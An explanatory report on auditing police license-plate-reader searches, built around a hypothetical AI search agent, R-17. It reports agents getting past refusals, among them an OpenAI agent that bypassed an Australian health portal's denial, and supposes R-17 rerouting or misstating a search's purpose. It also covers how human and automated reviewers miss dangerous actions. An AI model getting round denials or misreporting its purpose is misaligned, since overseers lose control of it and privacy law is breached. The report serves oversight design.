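If a supervisor reads a random 2% of searches, the chance of catching at least one of ten improper searches is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With only one improper search, the chance is 2%. Both figures assume that the supervisor recognizes every improper search they read. If the supervisor recognizes only half of them, the 18% falls to about 10%.

| What the supervisor reads | Time per day | Chance of reading at least one of ten improper searches |
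|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 searches | 33 hours 20 minutes | 100% |
| A 26% sample | 8 hours 40 minutes | 95% |
| A 2% sample | 40 minutes | 18% |
| All 25 grants, with their searches listed | 1 hour 40 minutes | Depends on how clearly they stand out |

Sampling works better against repeated misuse. A 2% sample of the Braselton chief's 600 searches would include about 12 on average. But those 12 would be spread over 13 months and might have looked ordinary unless someone had grouped them by plate.

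Grouping the log by user or plate takes a computer seconds. In Macon County, North Carolina, one deputy ran 28% of the sheriff's office's 13,698 searches, according to WFAE's *Tracking Flock use in a small county* (2026). The office dismissed him for misuse in October 2026, and state investigators are examining his case. A high count alone doesn't prove misuse, since the deputy might just have had the most cases, but a supervisor can use it to decide whose searches to read first. Katy's policy now combines a random audit every month with an audit of every officer each quarter.

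For agents, the grant is a more useful unit of review than the search. If each grant allows 40 searches, 1,000 searches could come from as few as 25 grants, which a supervisor can review in 100 minutes at four minutes per grant. For each grant, the supervisor reads the purpose and factual basis once, opens the source document and looks down the list of plates. A plate unrelated to the purpose is easier to spot in that list than in a random sample of searches, and the supervisor can notice when individually harmless searches add up to a record of somebody's life.

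A supervisor who reviews 40 searches in four minutes has six seconds for each, so the review works only if software has already checked each search against the limits of the grant.

### Approving without reading

Supervisors might read requests less carefully the more they have to approve. The best recent measurements come from programmers who use coding agents, which ask for permission before running commands. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

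Anthropic ran an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

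The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a sergeant whose name goes into a log. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated reviewer.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in real projects. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Their approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same, so easier work is an unlikely explanation. But the reviewers may have learned correctly that the agents were reliable, and the study did not count the errors the reviewers missed.

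Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed the approval they needed to use AI tools at work.

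Asking supervisors for approval less often may improve oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets hundreds of requests is more likely than one who gets five to approve a malicious action hidden among routine ones. Anthropic's data offer some support, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. Fatigue can't explain the whole difference, because people are more likely to disagree with a plan than with a command. Even so, the difference favours having supervisors approve whole grants rather than single searches.

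The information in the request probably matters too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for later studies, that people decide better when a request previews the effects of an action. For R-17, a preview could state how many drivers' records a search would return. The sergeant would then see a clear difference between a search for one full plate and a search for every grey car in the county.

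Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the programmer could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. A supervisor who refuses a search should therefore be able to see what the agent does next.

### Software as the reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to testers. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. Both the reviewer and the testers allowed another 110, about one in ten of the dangerous commands.

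Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer as a second language model that checks each risky action before it runs. It first makes a quick decision, erring towards blocking, then reasons at length about any action it has flagged. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to the wrong decision. A department could apply this to R-17 by having the reviewing software judge each search from the detective's justification, without R-17's added note.

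The same article reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In those misses, it usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In a department with 1,000 searches a day, that rate would mean about four false alarms a day, which a supervisor could easily check. But these rates come from programming, where a dangerous command often looks dangerous, while a search for the detective's former partner looks like any other plate search.

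Results also depend heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside trial of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in which the reviewer missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer doesn't examine. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

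Finding out how much any such tool misses takes many hours of review. According to Abusaid (2026), in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, Atlanta reported in September that an audit of 115,578 plate searches had flagged roughly 79 for further review. Suppose someone then read 1,000 of the unflagged searches at random, which would take 33 hours at two minutes each, and found nothing wrong. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of improper searches among the rest could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (with 95% confidence), or about 346 searches. Even if all 79 flagged searches were improper, the audit might have caught fewer than one in five improper searches.

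### Who reviews the reviewer

Flock sends its alerts to each agency's administrator, and in some towns the administrator is the police chief. Alerting the Braselton chief would have been a poor check on his own searches. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock, after a separate inquiry found that the detective had misused it too.

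Nobody should review their own searches or a grant they approved. In R-17's case, the sergeant approved the grant, so a lieutenant reviews its use. If the chief runs a search, the alert should go to someone the chief can't discipline, such as a city auditor or an outside agency. Langley hopes mayors and city managers will press for regular audits. Thirteen states already require departments to audit how officers use plate readers, according to researchers at New York University, but a department can comply with such a law and still audit badly.

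The log should also cover the reviewers. If it records when a reviewer opened each file, a city auditor can identify a supervisor who spent three minutes approving 25 grants. Public logs also let people with no ties to the department check for misuse, as in Milwaukee, where the victims found their own plates. This works only if the department releases the plates, which can expose innocent drivers and current investigations. A private lookup would reduce that risk by letting drivers prove that a car is theirs and learn only whether police have searched for it.

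A department can test its reviewers the way Anthropic tested programmers. Each month, the city auditor could add ten invented improper searches to the review queue, using plates that belong to no one, and count how many the supervisor reports. The auditor would mark them as tests in a separate record so that they don't corrupt the real log. If the supervisor reports only two, the department knows that its reviews are missing most improper searches. It can run the same test on the software.

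## Sharing across jurisdictions

A city auditor who checks R-17's searches can open the log, the case file and the plate records because one department holds all of them. If R-17 searches cameras in another state, the plate records belong to an agency that follows that state's law and has its own deletion dates and auditor. Washington State passed a plate-reader law in March 2026, and at least 23 other states have passed one since 2007, according to Government Technology. A search that is routine in one state may be illegal in another. Atstupenas, a former chair of the legal section of the International Association of Chiefs of Police, told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that the weakest policy in a wide network governs all the data in it.

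### The Illinois audit

Illinois passed a law in 2023 restricting what other states may do with its license plate data. The text quoted in MuckRock's *FOIA Request* bars sharing the data to enforce laws against abortion or to investigate people over their immigration status. An agency in another state must also declare in writing that it won't use the data for these purposes. Under the definitions in Illinois General Assembly's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions*, the law also covers privately owned cameras if their data reaches police.

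Flock made the declaration a step in its software in January 2024. Some agencies affirmed that they would comply, then repeatedly gave forbidden reasons for their searches. By 12 June 2025, Flock had cut off 47 agencies from Illinois data (Flock Safety, 2025). It also added a filter that excludes Illinois cameras from a search if the stated reason contains a forbidden term.

People can disagree about what a search was for, even when the log gives a reason. In May 2025, a Texas sheriff's office searched nationwide for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". According to Flock, the sheriff said her family feared she was hurt, which would make it a missing-person search. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) cites later reporting that police had considered criminal charges against her. The log entry fits both accounts,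 but Illinois law would allow a search for a missing person and not one to enforce an abortion ban.

The case led Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias to audit a sample of 12 local police agencies. In August 2025, Giannoulias announced that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had gained access to Illinois plate data, and ordered Flock to end that access. According to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*, Flock had been running a pilot programme with CBP that Flock's own leadership didn't know about. Flock then paused its federal pilots nationwide. Miller (2025), in *Giannoulias*, cites records from Boulder, Colorado, showing that CBP made at least 118 searches in one month, each covering at least 6,315 camera networks.

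Giannoulias called the access a clear violation of state law, but it is less certain that the access was illegal than that it happened. Miller's post notes that Giannoulias didn't say CBP was looking for immigration information. The quoted ban also concerns sharing with "any state or local jurisdiction", and CBP is a federal agency. *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) reports that Flock admitted it had no separate permissions for federal users but disputed the legal conclusion. The law sets no specific penalty for a violation.

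Adams also found that 14 Illinois police departments that publish their sharing lists gave access to 551 agencies outside the state. Other suppliers' systems have the same problem. Within weeks, Giannoulias's office found that CBP had accessed data from Forest Park, whose police used a Motorola system, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

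### Three doors in Washington

Washington State had no license plate reader law in 2025, but its Keep Washington Working Act barred police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. Researchers at the University of Washington requested search logs and sharing settings from 48 police agencies and compared what they received. They described three ways immigration authorities could get plate data.

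| Route | How it works | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | An agency shares its cameras directly with the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP | At least eight agencies had enabled this at some point in 2025 |
| Back door | The Border Patrol searches cameras whose owner has not explicitly authorized it | At least ten police departments |
| Side door | Local police run the search for federal agents | Two searches marked "ICE" by the Yakima County Sheriff's Office, and thousands with immigration-related reasons by agencies across the country |

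Border Patrol searches appeared in the logs of 17 agencies. These were the ten "back door" departments, six of the eight that shared directly, and the Yakima County Sheriff's Office, whose sharing settings the researchers had not yet received. The other two agencies that shared directly didn't release the relevant logs, so 17 is a minimum.

The "back door" may have been a sharing setting rather than a technical bypass. The ten departments might have joined Flock's National Lookup without realizing that it included the Border Patrol. An administrator can switch the lookup on with one checkbox, but the records didn't show whether anyone had done so. Only three agencies had no recorded searches through the back or side door, and all three appeared to limit access to police within Washington.

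The settings also did not accurately show what the system allowed. Renton's police had a list of 91 organizations that shared cameras with them, but their searches reached up to 6,511 networks. An auditor relying on the list would have missed nearly all of those networks.

### "A local decision"

Flock Safety says its customers choose whom to share with. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), chief executive Garrett Langley writes that cooperation with federal agencies is "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Some states require police to help immigration authorities and others forbid it, and Langley argues that elected bodies should settle the matter rather than a private company. Local police also work with federal agents on crimes such as child trafficking, so a ban on all federal access would block searches that most communities want.

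But a department can only make this decision if it knows what its settings do. In *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data* (Kaste, 2025), Renton's deputy chief said nobody there had ticked a box to give federal agencies access. A Flock spokesperson said the company had never opted an agency into sharing. NPR later added a correction because Flock had admitted in June that it mistakenly opened San Diego's data to other California departments.

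California bans police from sending license plate data out of the state. Its attorney general warned 20 departments that outside agencies could search their systems. Most seemed surprised, and 19 changed their settings, so those 19 seem not to have known that they had decided to share the data. The twentieth, El Cajon, argued that it could lawfully share with police in other states, and the attorney general sued.

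A setting that excludes federal agencies may not be enough, because state police can also run searches for immigration reasons. In January 2026, police from Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission ran 38 such searches, each covering more than 5,000 camera networks, according to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. The searches were found in the log of Ball State University in Indiana, whose cameras they included.

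Florida had enrolled nearly 800 of these officers in 287(g), a federal programme that gives state and local police some immigration powers, so they could run immigration searches without a request from a federal agent. A town that blocked ICE but shared with Florida's wildlife police would still have supplied data for deportations. Flock told 404 Media that its product blocks such searches in cities and states where the law bars cooperation with federal immigration authorities, and that customers elsewhere decide whether to allow them. A town without such a law that doesn't want its cameras used this way therefore has to change its settings itself.

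### Hiding names and plates from other agencies

A search across agencies leaves an entry in the log of each agency whose cameras it covers, so the Florida searches would have left more than 190,000 entries around the country.

In December 2025, Flock announced that it would remove details from these entries. *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures* (Colwell, 2025), an email to police in Niles, Illinois, describes the plan. Camera owners would no longer see the officer's name, plate, vehicle description or free-text reason. They would still see the searching agency, date, type of offence and an identifier for the search. Flock aimed to finish by 31 January 2026.

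Colwell's reasons are officer safety and the protection of investigations. According to an FBI summary quoted by Have I Been Flocked?, suspects could look up their own plates in published logs, learn that police were investigating them, and retaliate against officers or witnesses. The logs also revealed officers' working hours.

404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that a handful of departments had released logs without hiding the plates, which exposed searches by thousands of other departments. Van Pelt, the website's founder, criticizes the redaction but gives an example that supports part of Flock's case. In *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, a Houston officer's reason for a search includes a person's name, birth date, phone number and criminal history, all of which went to more than 3,000 agencies. Van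 Pelt would prefer to limit the length of the reason field.

Flock may not have carried out the whole plan. *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025), a company post published the day after the email, states that camera owners' logs include any reasons and case numbers. A March 2026 entry in Have I Been Flocked?'s *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* still lists "invest" as the reason. The logs no longer include names and plates, but at least some free text seems to remain.

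Without a name or plate, a camera owner who doubts a search has to quote the identifier to the searching agency, whose own officer is in question. There are also far too many searches to check this way. Van Pelt estimates that a town in the nationwide network would have around 150,000 outside searches a week to review. At two minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of work, not counting the time spent contacting agencies.

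Flock could protect investigations without hiding patterns by replacing each name and plate with a code that stays the same across searches. A camera owner could then see that one outside officer had searched for the same car 600 times, and ask for an explanation, without learning the officer's name or the plate number. The codes would need a secret key, since anyone can reverse a plain hash of a plate. Agencies should also keep the codes out of public releases, because a fixed code for an officer would still reveal that officer's working hours.

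Sometimes no log exists. The City of Mountain View, California, reported that several federal agencies had access to one camera, but it couldn't establish whether they had obtained any license plate data because Flock had not kept records for the period. The City of Pleasanton (2026) had a similar problem with an older Motorola system, which nobody had configured to record outside agencies' searches.

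### Exchanging one token for another

R-17 can't simply send its token to a database in another state, because the database accepts only tokens from an issuer it trusts. Organizations solve this with token exchange, in which a program trades a token from one issuer for a token from another. For R-17, it would work like this:

1. R-17's host asks the department's issuer for a token made out to the neighbouring state's issuer.
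2. The host presents this token to the neighbouring issuer.
3. The neighbouring issuer checks the signature and end time, and confirms that it has an agreement with R-17's department.
4. It applies its own rules and issues a new token for its own database.
5. The database checks the new token and runs the search.

The purpose of the search can disappear at step 4. The first token might say "burglary, case 26-0412", but the neighbouring issuer may have no field for another agency's case number, and it might replace "burglary" with its own broader category, "criminal investigation". The database checks only the new token, so R-17 could now search for any plate in any criminal investigation, even though both issuers worked as designed.

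Translating a stated reason can also permit a search for a purpose that the neighbouring state bans. One reason the Florida wildlife officers gave was "Immigration (criminal) - General Criminal Investigation". A system that converted this to "criminal investigation" would approve the search in a state that forbids immigration searches.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where information came from. The new token can carry the authority record, but the information record usually stays with R-17's host, so the neighbouring state can't tell whether the detective's request or a sentence planted in a document prompted the search.

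| What the neighbouring state wants to know | How it can find out |
|---|---|
| Which organization sent the request | From the department's signature |
| Whether the grant is still active | By asking the department's issuer; the token alone shows only an end time |
| Which agent and which person are behind it | From the department's signed statement, which it has to trust |
| Whether case 26-0412 exists | From a signed yes or no from the department's case register, if the department offers one |
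| Whether the plate has anything to do with the case | Only by seeing the case file |
| What R-17 will do with the result | It can't |

### R-17 crosses a state line

Suppose R-17's home state deletes plate data after 21 days and lets police help immigration authorities, while the neighbouring state deletes it after seven days and bans its use for immigration enforcement. Real laws differ in the same ways.

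The day after its first searches, R-17 gets a new grant, G-119, to look for the burglar's car in the neighbouring state from 09:00 to 10:00. By now the detective has the full plate, 5MRB820. A network that accepts only complete plates, as Flock's National Lookup does, would have rejected the witness's partial one.

At 09:10, the search returns one six-day-old sighting. The neighbouring database will delete the original the next day. Under the home state's rule, R-17's copy could last another 15 days, or 21 if the department's software wrongly counted from the day it received the sighting.

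Because of the short retention period, the search covers only the past week, so R-17 would be wrong to report that the car had never entered the state before then. The database should return the dates it searched along with the results.

At 09:30, a federal immigration officer asks the detective to help find the driver, which the detective's state allows. If R-17 sends a request marked "immigration", the neighbouring database rejects it and logs the refusal. If R-17 repeats the burglary search, the database accepts it, and only someone who knows about the federal request could tell that the stated reason is false.

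The detective could also forward the sighting from 09:10. That search was for a real burglary, so its log entry is accurate, and the neighbouring state would have no record of what was done with the result afterwards. 28 CFR Part 23 requires recipients of criminal intelligence to follow handling rules consistent with the sender's, but it does not cover these plate records.

Revocation doesn't solve this. If the sergeant withdraws G-119, the neighbouring state's token can keep working for a while, as R-17's own tokens could. If the neighbouring state cuts off R-17's whole department, as Flock cut off the 47 agencies from Illinois data, new searches stop but the department keeps its copies. The University of Washington researchers note that each police agency decides how long to keep its search results.

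Ending a contract may not stop data collection. Pleasanton terminated its Motorola contract in October 2025, but Motorola's records still listed the contract as active, and cameras at three locations kept recording plates until 8 July 2026.

### The Australian health portal

After a refusal, an agent may look for another route. R-17 might try a third state whose police can access the neighbouring state's cameras. Infosecurity Magazine recommends making any such change of route visible and subject to control.

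On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending during an internal exercise opened non-public files on an Australian government portal that holds Medicare statistics. The portal had denied its request, and the agent found a way around the restriction. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Business Today's *OpenAI AI agent bypassed restrictions on Australian government health website* reports that the information accessed consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

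OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing a general inbox. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that, according to the Australian government, the company had known about the access since August, so it waited between 10 and 40 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

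Services Australia had never granted the agent any permissions, so it had none to revoke. It also had to rely on OpenAI for much of the explanation, since the portal could record which files the agent opened but not what task it was working on. Police agencies that share data by agreement can name a contact and set a deadline for reporting incidents. The owner of a website that an agent enters uninvited has no such agreement, so the deadline has to come from the law or the AI company's policy.

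### Four ways to resolve the conflict

Agencies can agree to follow the stricter of their two rules, attach the rules to the data, enforce them where the data is stored, or review each other's use of it. The table shows how each remedy applies to the events of R-17's second morning.

| Remedy | Request marked "immigration" | Immigration search marked "burglary" | Sighting forwarded to the federal officer | Copy kept past seven days |
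|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strictest rule wins | Banned | Banned, but hard to detect | Banned, but only the home department can stop it | Banned, but only the home department can delete it |
| Rules travel with the data | No effect, because no data has moved yet | Restricts later use of the results | Blocked if software handles the transfer; not if the detective retypes it | Deleted by systems that obey the label |
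| Enforcement at the source | Refused | Allowed | No effect | No effect |
| Shared audit | The refusal is on record | Detectable by comparison with the case file | Detectable if the department logs what it passes on | Detectable if the department logs its deletions |

The first remedy is easy to state:

*allowed purposes = purposes allowed at home ∩ purposes allowed at the source*

*deletion date = the earlier of the two dates*

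The symbol ∩ means that a purpose must be on both lists. For R-17, burglary is an allowed purpose but immigration is not, and the copy of the sighting must be deleted the next day. The department should apply the rule to each record separately, because if a nationwide search had to satisfy every state's law at once, one state's ban would restrict data from all the others.

Sometimes neither law is simply stricter. If one state required an agency to keep search logs for at least two years and another required deletion after one, the agency could not comply with both. The same conflict arises when a court needs a plate sighting as evidence but the source state's law requires police to delete it. *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (Goldstein-Street, 2026) reports that Washington requires deletion of plate data after 21 days unless police need it as evidence. Agencies should agree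 on such exceptions before they share data.

To keep the rules with the data, the neighbouring database could label each sighting with its source, permitted purpose and deletion date. R-17's host would then copy the label to every file and summary that used the sighting. The label should link to the current rule as well as state the original one, because legislators can change the terms after a transfer, as they did when they overrode the order to delete Europol's data. Encrypting the sighting and destroying the key after seven days would also make encrypted copies in the home state unreadable, but would not affect anything R-17 had written in plain text.

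Enforcement at the source doesn't depend on the recipient's cooperation. Flock Safety switched off National Lookup for California agencies in March 2025 and blocked new sharing with other states that June (Flock Safety, 2026). Such a block is much harder to evade than a filter on stated reasons, but it also stops a legitimate search for a kidnapped child whose abductor has crossed the state border. Flock's newer offence filters are more selective, though The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* notes that it is unclear how they would stop an officer who lies. As a compromise, the neighbouring police could run the search themselves and send back only what the case needs, such as the town where the car was last seen.

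Of the four, only a shared audit can uncover a false reason, but it works after the search has been run. Each department would log the same request number, and an auditor with access to both logs and the case file would check a sample. Illinois and California both got results without reviewing every search. A sample of 12 agencies revealed CBP's access in Illinois, and letters from an official with the power to sue got 19 California departments to change their settings.

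Washington's new law strengthens official oversight of plate readers but may hinder the kind of outside research that uncovered the problem there. Agencies must register their plate readers with the state Attorney General's Office, and each agency's head must certify that its system meets the law's requirements. The law also exempts plate-reader data from public records requests, as MRSC's *Closing the Blinds* (2026) explains. If agencies can apply that exemption to their search logs, University of Washington researchers won't be able to repeat their study.
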